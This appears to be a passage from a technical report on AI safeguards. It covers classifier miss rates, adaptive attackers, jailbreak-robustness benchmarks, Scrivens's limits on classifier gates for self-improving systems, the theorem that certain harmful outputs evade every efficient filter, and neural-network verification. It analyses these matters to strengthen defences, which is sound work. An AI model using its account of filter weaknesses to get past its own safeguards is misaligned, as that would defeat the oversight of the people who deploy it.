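Suppose a classifier misses 0.5% of harmful messages in English and 10% of those in other languages. If 5% of the calibration cases are in other languages, the overall miss rate is 0.975%, just within a 1% target. If the clinic then opens in a new district and their share rises to 40%, the miss rate becomes 4.3%, even though the classifier has not changed. Calibrating each language separately would have prevented this, but developers can only do that for differences they have thought of.

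Attackers are harder to account for because they respond to the classifier. If the classifier misses 1% of attacks, someone who makes 300 independent attempts has a 95% chance of getting at least one through. The attacker can then reuse or publish that message, and the classifier will usually miss it again. Recalibrating on last month's attacks doesn't restore the guarantee, because next month's attackers will adapt to the new threshold.

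Evaluators have therefore proposed reporting several measurements instead of one miss rate. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in June 2026, makes seven recommendations. Companies would test their safeguards on shared benchmarks and report the results for each category of biological risk, along with how often the safeguards block harmless prompts. They would also report how easily people can bypass the safeguards and how well the model performs after a bypass, because a bypass that leaves the model giving vague or wrong answers is less dangerous than one that preserves its full ability.

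GovAI also wants a separate assessment for each major way of offering a model, since the same model may have different safeguards on different platforms. The requirements would become stricter as models become more useful for biological misuse, and companies would reassess their safeguards after new findings. Vetted researchers could get access with fewer restrictions and more oversight.

*BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) tested 16 combinations of AI models and agent software. The systems failed to recognise many concealed threats and refused a significant share of routine research tasks, and refusal rates varied widely between providers. The paper argues that a consumer assistant open to everyone should not have to meet the same standard as a restricted platform for verified scientists. This supports measuring both missed threats and mistaken refusals in each setting.

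MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* describes a benchmark that scores a system on ordinary prompts and again under a standard set of jailbreaks, using the same criteria both times. The difference between the scores measures how much those attacks weaken the system. However, developers can train against a standard set, so a small difference may not predict how the system handles new attacks.

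These measurements help buyers compare systems, but they do not bound the failure rate. If an expert finds a bypass in 40 hours, the next attacker might need only four.

### Scrivens's argument against classifier gates

Scrivens (2026) argues in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* that classifiers have a limit that better training cannot remove. The paper considers an AI system that repeatedly proposes changes to its own weights and a gate that accepts or rejects each change. The gate's miss rate, δ, is the share of unsafe changes it accepts. Its true positive rate, TPR, is the share of safe changes it accepts, so its false-block rate is 1 − TPR.

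Scrivens sets two conditions for an unlimited number of steps. The sum of δ over all steps must be finite, which leaves some chance that the system never accepts an unsafe change. The sum of TPR must be infinite, so that the system never stops improving.

In the simplest case, a classifier gives each change a score. The scores of unsafe changes follow a bell curve centred on 0, and those of safe changes follow one centred on Δ. Both curves have a standard deviation of 1, so Δ measures how well the classifier separates the two groups. Let Φ(z) be the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If the gate accepts every change that scores above t, then

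δ = 1 − Φ(t) = Φ(−t), so t = −Φ⁻¹(δ)

TPR = 1 − Φ(t − Δ) = Φ(Δ − t) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(δ) + Δ)

By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, no other rule based on these scores accepts more safe changes at the same δ.

Scrivens then considers a million steps with a total risk budget of 1, which allows δ = 0.000001 at each step. Φ⁻¹(0.000001) is about −4.753. Adding Δ = 1 gives −3.753, and Φ(−3.753) is about 0.000087. The gate therefore accepts about 87 safe changes in a million. For comparison, Scrivens assumes that a verifier, a gate that accepts only changes it can prove safe, accepts half of them, or 500,000.

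The result depends heavily on Δ. The table gives the same formula's results for other values of Δ, along with the corresponding AUC, the ranking measure that LatchBio applied to Shieldstral.

| Separation Δ | AUC | Safe changes accepted per million, at δ = 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.760 | 87 |
| 2 | 0.921 | about 2,900 |
| 3 | 0.983 | about 40,000 |
| 4 | 0.998 | about 226,000 |
| 5 | 0.9998 | about 597,000 |

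At Δ = 5, the classifier accepts about 60% of safe changes at each step, more than the 50% that Scrivens assumes for the verifier. But this share falls as the number of steps grows, to about 16% when the same total budget is spread over a billion steps.

Over an unlimited number of steps, Scrivens proves that the sum of TPR is finite whenever δ at step n is at most c/nᵖ with p above 1. For example, if Δ = 1 and δ = 1/n², TPR at step n is at most e·n^(−4/3), and these bounds sum to less than 10. The proof does not cover every budget with a finite total. If δ shrinks only as fast as 1/(n ln² n), Scrivens acknowledges that the best possible classifier might meet both conditions.

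### How far the result carries over to outputs

The formula for TPR holds for any score that follows these bell curves, including one that rates how safe a message is. Only the size of Δ and the number of steps change. On three simulated robots, Scrivens measured separations between 0.059 and 0.091. A classifier in that setting has to predict a network's behavior from its weights, whereas a message classifier reads the message itself.

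Message classifiers can separate the groups much better. Anthropic's 2025 system let through 4.4% of synthetic attacks and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. If the scores followed bell curves, Δ would be about 4.4. But a test on 10,000 attacks is too small to show the shape of the curves at one-in-a-million rates, and attackers look for messages that lower Δ.

The two conditions also suit changes to a system better than they suit its outputs. An unsafe change remains in the system and can affect everything it does afterwards, so even one may be intolerable. A bad message usually does its harm once. In the earlier example, the clinic's assistant wrote 10 bad messages in every 1,000. At 1,000 messages a day, it would take about 274 years to write a million bad ones.

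If the clinic instead tolerates one miss a year among 3,650 bad messages, δ must be about 0.00027. A classifier with Δ = 3 would then block about 68% of the acceptable messages, and one with Δ = 5 would block about 6%. Blocking acceptable messages is a real drawback, but the clinic can measure it, and a better classifier blocks fewer of them.

The theorem also assumes that safe and unsafe changes overlap in the classifier's input features. Any classifier that accepts some safe changes must then also accept some unsafe ones, so it can reach δ = 0 only by rejecting everything. The verifier avoids this because it has a proof that a certain region of weights contains only safe changes. The overlap premise is false for any gate that can recognise that region, and a classifier that received the distance from the old weights as a feature could learn the verifier's rule. The verifier's advantage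 in the theorem therefore comes from the proof, which the classifier lacks.

### What the verifier counts as safe

The verifier starts from weights θ₀ that have passed a safety check with some margin m, such as the smallest distance between a robot and any obstacle. It also needs a Lipschitz constant L, which guarantees that moving the weights by a distance s moves the robot's path by at most L·s. Any weight change smaller than r = m/L therefore keeps the robot clear of the obstacles.

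Scrivens (2026) tested this in *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* on a simulated robot whose controller had 240 weights. The margin was 0.326 and the estimate of L was 44.57, so the verifier accepted changes smaller than 0.0073. "Safe" meant that the robot avoided three obstacles on 100 fixed pairs of start and target positions, and the proof covers only those pairs. Scrivens replies that a classifier is also reliable only on inputs like its training data. That is true, but the guarantee is still much narrower than the word "safe" suggests.

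The definition of safe is even narrower for language models. In the theoretical paper's test on GPT-2, an early language model, a changed model counted as safe if its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, stayed below twice its starting value. A model could meet that standard and still explain how to make a poison.

The companion paper also tested Qwen2.5-7B, a larger language model, during 200 steps of further training. The model counted as safe if it passed a check with 10 adversarial prompts. The verifier accepted 158 steps by distance alone, and the model passed the full check at each of the other 42. Scrivens then repeated the training with 50 prompts in the check. This time the verifier accepted 151 steps by distance, but the model failed 20 of the 49 full checks and counted as unsafe at the end. The zero failures in the first run therefore depended on how little the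 check covered.

The guarantee also requires a correct value of L. For the language models, Scrivens estimated L from samples and multiplied the estimate by five as a safety margin. L was also estimated in a robot-arm task with obstacles, where one of five runs accepted 6 unsafe changes in 400 checks. Scrivens proved bounds on L for robot controllers with up to 17,408 weights, but using them reduced the limit on permitted changes, from 0.0238 to 0.00003 for the largest controller.

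None of the 18 classifier versions Scrivens tried on the 240-weight controller met the two conditions. One accepted 37% of unsafe changes and 42% of safe ones, which is only slightly better than chance. Another, retrained every 50 steps, rejected everything after step 42. A deep network classified all its training examples correctly but still accepted many unsafe changes in the test.

But the classifiers judged changes about 30 times larger than those in the verifier's main test. When Scrivens tested the verifier on changes of the larger size, it accepted none. At the smaller size, it accepted all 500 proposals, and all were safe, so a gate that accepted everything would have done equally well. Counting accepted changes favours the verifier, because a tiny improvement counts as much as a large one.

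Scrivens also tested classifiers on artificial data with separations Δ from 0.5 to 2. At Δ = 2, the best one accepted 18.5% of unsafe cases and 86.4% of safe ones, almost exactly as the formula predicts. With a total risk budget of 1 over 500 steps, the formula allows at most 95 safe acceptances at Δ = 2, compared with the verifier's 500. At Δ = 5, it would allow about 492. The experiments confirm the trade-off for weak classifiers but did not test separations large enough for a classifier to compete with the verifier.

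### Harm that no efficient filter can detect

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, use cryptography to prove a different kind of limit. Their theorem on output filters covers every efficient program that reads a prompt and an answer and decides whether to block the answer. It states that for every language model M and every measure of harm H, there are another model M′ and another measure of harm H′ such that:

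- M′ can produce outputs that are harmful according to H′;
- H′ and H agree on almost all outputs of M;
- no efficient filter can distinguish the harmful outputs of M′ from ordinary outputs of M noticeably better than by guessing.

In the theorem, M′ and H′ do not depend on the choice of filter, so the same pair defeats every efficient filter, including filters that use more computation than the model. However, the theorem shows only that such a pair exists, not that the model a company actually uses and the ordinary understanding of harm form one.

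The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles are secure. These puzzles are quick to create but take a long, fixed series of steps to solve, even with many computers working in parallel. The version in the proof relies on repeatedly squaring a number modulo the product of two large primes. Nobody has proved that this calculation has no shortcut, though cryptographers have decades of experience with it. A large quantum computer would break this version. Newer puzzles may withstand quantum computers, but Ball and colleagues leave open whether their theorems can be based on them.

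The theorem also requires outputs that vary enough and a measure of harm, H′, that neither the model nor the filter has access to. Ball and colleagues interpret H′ as whether an output leads to harm in the real world. Their example is a complicated business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain kinds of client.

Their main theorem concerns filters that read only the prompt. For every sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there are a model and a source of malicious prompts such that these prompts make the model produce harmful outputs, and no filter that runs much faster than the model can reliably distinguish them from the innocent ones. The theorem again assumes secure time-lock puzzles. If the model and the attacker share a secret key, the result extends to all efficient prompt filters and needs only the weaker assumption that there are one-way functions, which are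 easy to compute but hard to reverse. Ball and colleagues prove a related limit for filters that may rewrite a prompt instead of blocking it.

The prompt theorem assumes that the filter cannot see inside the model while it runs. The linear probe in Anthropic's newer system reads the model's activations, so the theorem does not apply to it and leaves open whether a probe would catch such attacks.

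Ball and colleagues accept that the models in their prompt theorems may behave in contrived ways, but reply that weaknesses that first looked artificial have later led to real attacks, such as the 2016 theft of more than $60 million through a flaw in contracts on the Ethereum blockchain. Their argument is a good reason not to treat any external filter as proof of safety, but it gives no estimate of how often a filter would fail against today's models and attackers.

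The result also doesn't apply to any property that is easy to check. Ball and colleagues note that output filters are trivial to build when harmful outputs are easy to recognize. The dosing limit is easy to check because a hidden message cannot make a total of 9 units look like 6.

A constraint layer also needs an easy check, because it has to compute which outputs are allowed. If the clinic can state a property exactly, it can use either a constraint layer or an exact filter. The theorem gives no reason to prefer a hard constraint for the free-text advice, because the clinic can't state the property exactly there and a layer would have nothing to enforce.

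The theorem would not apply if the clinic used a stricter stand-in that let the assistant choose only from 1,024 approved messages. Each choice would then carry at most 10 bits of information, which is too little variation for the proof to work. But a simple filter that blocked every other message would give the same protection as a layer.

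## Proving properties of a trained network or classifier

A program called a verifier tries to prove that a trained network's output has a given property for every input in a chosen region. This works well for small networks with numerical inputs, but is much harder for models that read text.

### Bounding the output of two neurons

Suppose the dosing assistant's network had only one input and two neurons. The input x is the carbohydrate in the next meal, in tens of grams, and the mealtime dose is

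m = h₁ − h₂, with h₁ = max(0, x) and h₂ = max(0, x − 5)

The dose rises by 1 unit for every 10 grams until it reaches 5 units, then stays there. The clinic wants a proof that the dose never exceeds 6 units for any meal from 0 to 80 grams (x from 0 to 8).

Bound propagation passes this whole range through the network, one layer at a time. This puts h₁ between 0 and 8 and h₂ between 0 and 3, so the dose lies between 0 − 3 = −3 and 8 − 0 = 8. These bounds are sound but too loose to prove the limit. The upper bound combines h₁ = 8, which requires an 80-gram meal, with h₂ = 0, which requires a meal of at most 50 grams.

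Tighter methods keep track of how each neuron depends on the input. For any slope s between 0 and 1, h₂ is at least s(x − 5), so

m ≤ x − s(x − 5)

With s = 0, the highest value in the region is 8 again. With s = 1 it is 5, which proves the limit. The α-CROWN method adjusts such slopes automatically to tighten the bounds.

If the bounds are still too loose, a verifier can use branch and bound, which splits the problem into cases and bounds each one separately. For meals of up to 50 grams, h₂ is 0 and the dose is x, which is at most 5. For larger meals, h₂ is x − 5 and the dose is exactly 5. Each neuron that could be either zero or positive can double the number of cases. With 300 such neurons there could be about 10⁹⁰ cases, so verifiers split only where they have to.

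Solver-based verifiers search for a counterexample, here a value of x from 0 to 8 that gives a dose above 6. The solver checks the same two cases as sets of inequalities. For a small meal, the dose would exceed 6 only if x were both at most 5 and above 6. For a large meal, it would exceed 6 only if 5 were greater than 6. Both are impossible, so the property holds. If the limit were 4 units, the solver could return x = 4.5, a 45-gram meal for which the dose is too high.

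Networks that compute the same function can differ in how easy they are to verify. The formula 5 − max(0, 5 − x) gives the same doses with one neuron, and simple ranges now give the exact bounds, 0 and 5. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) describes an extension of universal approximation to networks that can be verified with simple ranges, but the construction is likely to be exponential in the size of the input domain. Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but some proofs may still fail.

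### From ACAS Xu to current verifiers

In 2017, Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and colleagues introduced Reluplex, an early solver for neural networks. The name combines ReLU, the function max(0, z), with simplex, a standard method for solving systems of linear inequalities. They tested it on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that uses 45 small networks to recommend turns. Each 300-neuron network takes five numbers describing the aircraft's situation and returns five scores, and the system chooses the turn with the lowest score. One property requires the score for "clear of conflict" to stay below a fixed value when another aircraft is far away and much slower.

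The original checks took between seconds and days, and some never finished. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports current verifiers' results on 186 checks of the same networks, with a limit of 116 seconds per check. Three verifiers solved every check, proving the property in 139 and finding a counterexample in the other 47. The networks therefore lacked the desired property in about a quarter of the checks.

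α,β-CROWN won the competition and solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. It combines bound propagation on graphics processors with branch and bound. Vibecheck, a verifier that two developers built in two months using Anthropic's Claude Code, came second with 3,108. The table shows α,β-CROWN's results on six sets of problems.

| Task | Parameters in each network | Proved | Violated | Unsolved |
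|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu turn advice | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classification | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Power-grid settings stay near physical limits | 4,000–680,000 | 62 | 6 | 1 |
| Image labels, convolutional networks | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Image labels, VGGNet16 | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Image labels, small transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network's properties are to prove. VGGNet16 is by far the largest network in the table, but some of its properties allow only one pixel to change. The two transformers are tiny (Llama-3.1-8B has about 100,000 times as many parameters as the larger one), but α,β-CROWN left more than a third of their problems unsolved.

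Training networks to be easier to verify did not remove the difficulty either. One image classifier trained this way labelled 84% of its test images correctly. α,β-CROWN proved that 66% of the images would keep the correct label if every colour value changed by up to 2/255 of its range. It ran out of time on another 7%, even with 1,000 seconds per image.

The sentence-classification problems come closest to checking a safety classifier. They use questions about whether a chatbot is human and medical queries that could lead to harmful advice. Each sentence was reworded in several ways that kept its meaning, every version was converted into 30 numbers, and a box was drawn around the resulting points. The verifier had to prove that a small network labels every point in the box correctly, and it found a counterexample for 61% of the boxes. A successful proof covers only the small network, not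 the language model that converts sentences into numbers.

The competition's new file format also allows properties that compare several runs of a network, such as the clinic's rule that a larger meal should never lead to a smaller dose. Several verifiers found a counterexample for every problem in a set of 50 monotonicity problems for ACAS Xu networks.

### When the verifier is wrong

A verifier is a program and can contain mistakes. In the main track, Ladner and colleagues counted one incorrect result from the verifier α,β-CROWN, 58 from nnenum and 94 from NeuralSAT. These totals include violations reported without a valid counterexample. A false proof is more dangerous because engineers may rely on it to deploy the network. It is also harder to detect, since the organisers can recognise one only if another verifier finds a counterexample or they already know the answer.

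On the small transformers, for example, a verifier called ACT, which finished tenth overall, reported proofs for all 200 problems, 77 more than the winner. Nobody found a counterexample to any of the 200. However, the designers had removed most of the images with known counterexamples, and they warn that the set may therefore fail to expose unsound verifiers.

Rounding also complicates verification, because many verifiers use exact real numbers in their analysis while a running network uses finite precision. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that missed the required conditions by a small amount, so one verifier could prove a property while another received credit for refuting it. In 2026, a counterexample had to meet the input conditions exactly. If it met the output conditions only to within 0.0001, the verifier still earned points, but the result could not overturn another verifier's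 proof. The organisers want verifiers to eventually produce proofs that a separate program can check.

### Certifying the last layer of a guardrail classifier

Kezins and colleagues apply verification to guardrail classifiers. Bounds for a complete transformer become too loose to be useful as errors build up from layer to layer, so they verify only the last layer. By that point, the model has turned the whole exchange into a list of numbers x, and the last layer computes a score with the same formula as Anthropic's linear probe:

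f(x) = σ(wᵀx + b)

The aim is to choose a region of representations that stands for harmful text and prove that every point in it scores above the threshold τ. Suppose the region is a box in which each coordinate xᵢ lies between lᵢ and uᵢ. The lowest value of wᵀx + b in the box is

z_min = Σᵢ min(wᵢlᵢ, wᵢuᵢ) + b

The formula uses the worst value of each coordinate separately: the lower end for a positive weight and the upper end for a negative one. Since σ is increasing, the whole box passes if σ(z_min) is above τ. The calculation is exact and goes through the coordinates only once.

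A logistic classifier with weights (2, −1) and a bias of −1 has its lowest score on the box [1, 2] × [0, 1.5] at the point (1, 1.5), where z = 2 − 1.5 − 1 = −0.5 and the score is 0.38. This is below a threshold of 0.5, so the box fails. If the second side shrinks to [0, 0.5], the lowest score is at (1, 0.5), where z = 0.5 and the score is 0.62, so the smaller box passes.

Kezins and colleagues trained three classifiers, based on the language models BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, and built their regions from 10,000 toxic exchanges. They rotated each box to fit the points closely and applied the same rotation to the weights, which leaves every score unchanged. For each classifier, they tried one box around all the exchanges and several smaller boxes around clusters of them.

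They also used two thresholds. The "optimal" threshold best balanced misses against false blocks on 100 harmful and 100 harmless test examples. The "pessimistic" threshold was low enough to catch all 100 harmful examples. The two thresholds were the same for Llama. Every configuration of boxes failed at both thresholds.

Running the classifiers on the 10,000 exchanges would have shown that the single boxes fail, without any proof, because a box that contains a missed example must fail. Some of the toxic exchanges inside them scored as low as 0.070 with BERT, 0.003 with Llama and 0.002 with GPT-2, far below either threshold. Each pessimistic threshold had a clean record on 100 examples but missed other exchanges among the 10,000, so such a record establishes little.

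### Certificates that give a probability

The boxes all failed, so a second method gives more informative results. Kezins and colleagues fitted one or more multidimensional Gaussian distributions (bell curves) to the harmful representations and calculated how much of the fitted distribution scores above the threshold. If x follows a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, then wᵀx + b is also Gaussian, with mean wᵀμ + b and variance wᵀΣw.

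With the same weights as before, suppose the mean is (1.5, 0.75) and the coordinates vary independently, with standard deviations of 0.3 and 0.8. Then z has a mean of 3 − 0.75 − 1 = 1.25 and a variance of 4 × 0.09 + 0.64 = 1. A score of 0.5 corresponds to z = 0, which is 1.25 standard deviations below the mean. The certificate therefore covers about 89% of the distribution.

The table compares the certificates with direct counts on the test examples.

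| Base model | Certified share, optimal threshold | Harmful examples caught, optimal threshold | Certified share, pessimistic threshold | Harmless examples blocked, pessimistic threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 55% | 86 of 100 | 100% | 59 of 100 |
| GPT-2 | 90% | 85 of 100 | 98% | 83 of 100 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80% | 100 of 100 | 80% | 3 of 100 |

BERT's certificate reaches 100% only at a threshold that blocks most harmless text. At the optimal threshold, the certificate covers 55% of the fitted distribution, yet the classifier caught 86% of the harmful test examples. The thresholds were chosen on those same examples, which inflates the counts somewhat, but a gap of 31 percentage points suggests that the fitted bell curve describes the real examples poorly. For Llama, the fit also ignored all correlations between coordinates, because there were too few examples to estimate them. Counting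 how many of the 10,000 exchanges score above the threshold would be a simpler way to estimate the miss rate and would not depend on a fitted curve.

### Does a point in the box correspond to any text?

Almost no point in a box corresponds to a real text, because the box contains infinitely many points and a classifier with a maximum input length can receive only finitely many texts. The worst point is especially unlikely to match a text because every coordinate takes its worst value at once. Llama-3.1-8B represents an exchange with 4,096 coordinates. If these varied independently between −1 and 1 and all had a weight of 1, the sum at the worst point would be −4,096, while about 95% of random points would have a sum between −74 and 74.

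Kezins and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can turn the worst point back into a prompt. A failed box is therefore weak evidence that a harmful text can get past the classifier. The toxic exchanges with very low scores are much stronger evidence because they are real texts.

A box that passed would be more useful, because the proof would cover every text whose representation lies inside it. But Llama's boxes contained at most 28% of the held-out harmful examples, so even a successful proof would not have covered the rest. An attacker could also reword a request until its representation fell outside the box. Ruling that out would require a proof about the earlier layers, which this method skips.

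The last layer is the easiest part of the classifier to understand. It divides the space of representations with a flat boundary and flags everything on one side. The largest region anyone could certify is that entire side, which is exactly what the classifier already flags. Which representations come from harmful text is a harder question, and it cannot be determined from the last layer's weights.

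### Bounding the probability of an acceptable text

BEAVER calculates bounds on the probability that a language model's answer to a single prompt will satisfy an exact, prefix-closed constraint.

BEAVER keeps a tree of partial texts and their probabilities. It starts with a lower bound of 0 and an upper bound of 1, then repeats three steps:

1. It picks the most probable unfinished text and runs the model once to get the probabilities of the next token.
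2. It discards every token that breaks the constraint and subtracts the probability of those texts from the upper bound.
3. If the text can end acceptably at this point, it adds the probability of that ending to the lower bound.

The gap between the bounds is the total probability of the unfinished texts. Anywhere from none to all of that probability could end in acceptable texts, so the true value always lies between the bounds. Unlike a statistical estimate, these bounds hold regardless of luck in sampling, and they are valid whenever a developer stops.

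Suresh and colleagues illustrate this with the model that writes computer commands. Forbidden commands have a combined probability of 0.10 at the first token, so the upper bound falls to 0.90. An empty answer breaks no rule and has probability 0.01, so the lower bound rises to 0.01. After ten runs of the model, the bounds are 0.70 and 0.80. The alternative is to sample complete answers and add up the probabilities of the distinct ones. Ten samples took 34 runs, produced only four different answers and gave bounds of 0.448 and 0.93.

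The main experiments allowed up to 100 runs per prompt. In one task, models had to write correct formulas for 100 maths problems. In another, they completed 204 pieces of code after a jailbreak prompt that encouraged insecure programming. The table gives the average bounds for the maths problems and the number of coding prompts that each method proved risky, meaning the chance of insecure code was above 10%.

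| Model | Maths bounds, sampling | Maths bounds, BEAVER | Risky coding prompts, sampling | Risky coding prompts, BEAVER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 34.1–43.3% | 34.3–35.6% | 9 | 68 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 35.6–70.4% | 39.5–43.9% | 1 | 53 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 38.4–54.1% | 40.4–42.6% | 2 | 86 |
| Llama3.3-70B | 43.0–55.2% | 43.5–45.4% | 0 | 50 |

In a privacy test, BEAVER proved that 66 to 69 of 100 prompts, depending on the model, had more than a 10% risk of making the model reveal an email address. Sampling proved this for 15 to 20 prompts.

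These results are better evidence of risk than of safety. A coding prompt missing from the count may still be dangerous, because BEAVER may have run out of attempts before it could show the danger. A developer needs a high lower bound to call a prompt safe, and Suresh and colleagues do not report the lower bounds for the coding task. In addition, code counts as insecure only if a pattern-matching program flags it, so the bounds do not reflect vulnerabilities that the program misses.

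The method needs a lot of computation for each prompt. On the maths problems, the average gap for Qwen2.5-14B was still 6.5 percentage points after 100 seconds on a machine with four A100 graphics processors. At 100 seconds each, 1,000 of the clinic's prompts would take about 28 hours. The tests also limited answers to 16 or 32 tokens. BEAVER would need at least 270 runs to finish a single 270-token message to a patient. If the model almost always writes messages that long, the lower bound would still be close to zero after 100 runs.

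BEAVER also needs the model's full next-token probabilities, and each bound applies only to the sampling settings used to compute it. When Suresh and colleagues lowered Qwen3-4B's temperature from 1 to 0.33, which makes the model favour likely tokens more strongly, the number of coding prompts proved risky rose from 68 to 110.

A developer who can test a constraint at every token can usually enforce it with constrained decoding instead. BEAVER is still useful in that case, because a low upper bound is a sign that masking may distort the model's output.

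### One proof or a check on every output

A proof about a network's weights adds no delay while the system runs, and a failed proof attempt can reveal a fault before anyone is hurt. These advantages matter most when blocking an output is itself dangerous. For example, if a run-time check rejected a turn recommendation seconds before a collision, the aircraft would still need another instruction. A proof can also cover comparisons between inputs and stability under small changes to an image, which a run-time check can't establish from one output.

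But the proof applies to one set of weights and one region of inputs, so engineers have to run the verifier again after retraining. This is manageable for ACAS Xu, where the time limits for all 186 checks add up to six hours. The running system also has to check that each input is inside the region. The two-neuron proof covers meals of up to 80 grams, so a 90-gram meal would need a new proof or a fallback.

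A run-time check tests the actual output, so it works equally well for a network with two neurons or 100 billion parameters. Checking the dose limit takes three comparisons. The check needs no new proof after retraining, but the clinic has to decide what happens when an order fails the check.

A check can also catch errors introduced after the network produces its output, which a proof about the network does not cover. Suppose a fault in the dispensing software doubles a 5-unit order from the two-neuron network. The proof that the network never orders more than 6 units is still correct, but only a check on the final order would stop the patient from receiving 10.

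## Choosing between the two approaches and combining them

A formula can check the dosing assistant's doses but not its advice, so the system needs more than one kind of safeguard. Its developers have to weigh the drawbacks of each safeguard and plan for what happens when one blocks an output.

### The costs side by side

The table gives one figure for each drawback, taken from the experiments and calculations in earlier sections. The figures for numerical outputs come from HardNet, except the slow case, which comes from Banerjee and colleagues' planning shield. The text figures come from Verma's tests of Qwen3-8B and Li and colleagues' work on masking software. The classifier figures come from Anthropic's systems, except the last, which follows from the 3/n rule.

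| Cost | Constraint layer for numbers | Constrained decoding for text | Learned classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses that remain | 0.00 (largest violation) | 0% invalid calls | 4.4% of synthetic attacks |
| Loss of task accuracy | 1% worse objective | 1.2 points on maths problems | 0 on outputs that pass |
| Typical running cost | 20 times the plain network's time | 27% more time per token | 1% more computation |
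| Slow case | 0.4 seconds per step | 26 milliseconds per token | 24% more computation |
| False blocks | 0 acceptable outputs altered | Under 1% of texts misjudged by most tools | 0.05% of real traffic |
| Engineering effort | 17 times the training time | 28 seconds of preparation per schema | 3,700 hours of public red-teaming |
| Work after a change | 0 new proofs after retraining | 19 minutes for 41 new grammars | 3,000 harmful test messages to show a 0.1% miss rate |

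The zeros in the table are easy to misread. HardNet's zero covers only the limits its developers wrote down, and only 57.5% of Qwen3-8B's fully valid calls were correct. The classifier's zero for accuracy excludes the answers it replaces with a refusal or a weaker model's reply. The drop in score from masking also depends heavily on the model, since Llama-3.1-8B lost 25.3 points on the same maths problems.

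Engineers can calculate the longest possible delay in advance for a layer with a fixed number of operations. A layer that repeats a correction needs a limit on the number of passes and a fallback for when it reaches that limit. A classifier does the same work for every token, so its total delay grows with the length of the message. If the clinic holds each message until the classifier has read it all, a 270-token message at 10 milliseconds per token arrives after 2.7 seconds instead of appearing word by word.

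For the doses, an exact check is clearly the better choice. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 orders exceed the limit. A classifier that misses 5% of those orders and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest would let one overdose through and stop about ten good orders. An exact check takes three comparisons and makes neither kind of error.

For the advice, the clinic has to choose between a rule that allows only approved sentences and a classifier. In the earlier example, 10 of every 1,000 draft messages were bad, and the rule blocked all 10 along with 290 acceptable ones. A classifier with the error rates just given would block only about 10 acceptable messages per 1,000 drafts, but it would let through one bad message in every 2,000 drafts on average. The rule therefore blocks about 560 more acceptable messages for each additional bad one it stops. It is the better choice only if one bad message does more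 harm than sending 560 leaflets unnecessarily.

### The argument for proofs

Some researchers think that safety-critical AI needs proofs even where classifiers seem to need fewer resources. Dalrymple and colleagues propose "guaranteed safe AI", which has three parts: a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings; a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects; and a verifier, which checks the system against both. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) had earlier made a stronger claim in *Provably safe systems*, that only proof can make people sure of controlling AI.

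The argument for requiring proofs of safety begins with the limits of testing. Tegmark and Omohundro expect that malicious AI will very likely find and exploit the weaknesses of any system without such a proof. Dalrymple and colleagues cite bridges as a precedent. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a deeper theory of engineering later brought failures below 0.4% per decade. Andrew Dickson replies in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that structural engineers' models give estimates, not guarantees. The bridge example is good evidence for the value of better theory, but it doesn't show that the theory must provide proofs.

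Advocates also rely on proofs being far easier to check than to find. An untrusted AI system can propose a design together with a proof, but it can't prove a false theorem, however capable it is. A small trusted program, the gatekeeper, accepts the design only if the proof is valid.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that even a model with a few billion parameters is far too large to verify. Nora Ammann, a co-author of the guaranteed safe AI paper, largely agrees in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, but she replies that the proofs are about the world model and what the outputs do in it, so nobody has to reason about the weights. Tegmark and Omohundro instead expect AI to discover useful algorithms and rewrite them as ordinary code with a proof attached, so that most powerful systems in use would not be neural networks. Hatfield-Dodds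 doubts that such code can compete at the tasks machine learning does best, and giving written advice in plain language is one of those tasks.

### Can the world model be good enough?

Most of the dispute is about the world model. Dickson's example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers had used formal verification to rule out certain faults in the lander's software, but their proof did not cover the landing itself or a defective transistor. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes roughly 20% of the risk to software, so perfect code would still leave about 80% of it.

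Biology is even harder to simulate. Dickson cites a 2022 simulation of one very simple cell, with two billion atoms, that covered 20 minutes of the cell's life. A human body has about 36 trillion cells. Even a perfect simulator would need measurements of the body's starting state, and a map of one-millionth of a human brain takes up 1.4 petabytes.

Ammann replies that a world model can be vague as long as it is sound, meaning that whatever really happens stays within the range the model allows. For example, to show that a virus cannot infect people, she proposes checking each of its proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells, without simulating a body. She accepts that this test would also rule out some useful gene therapies.

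The same trade-off would arise with insulin. Suppose one unit lowers a patient's glucose by between 1 and 3 millimoles per litre. Her level is 12 and must not fall below 4. A sound model must account for the strongest response, so it allows at most 8/3, or about 2.7 units. If her body responds weakly, that dose leaves her at 9.3, and she may need more insulin than the model permits. *Science of Safe AI* reports the same concern among its workshop participants, that planning for exaggerated worst cases can make a system so cautious that it becomes less safe.

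A model that is only probably right gives a weaker guarantee the longer the system runs. Dalrymple and colleagues give the formula. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that is proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

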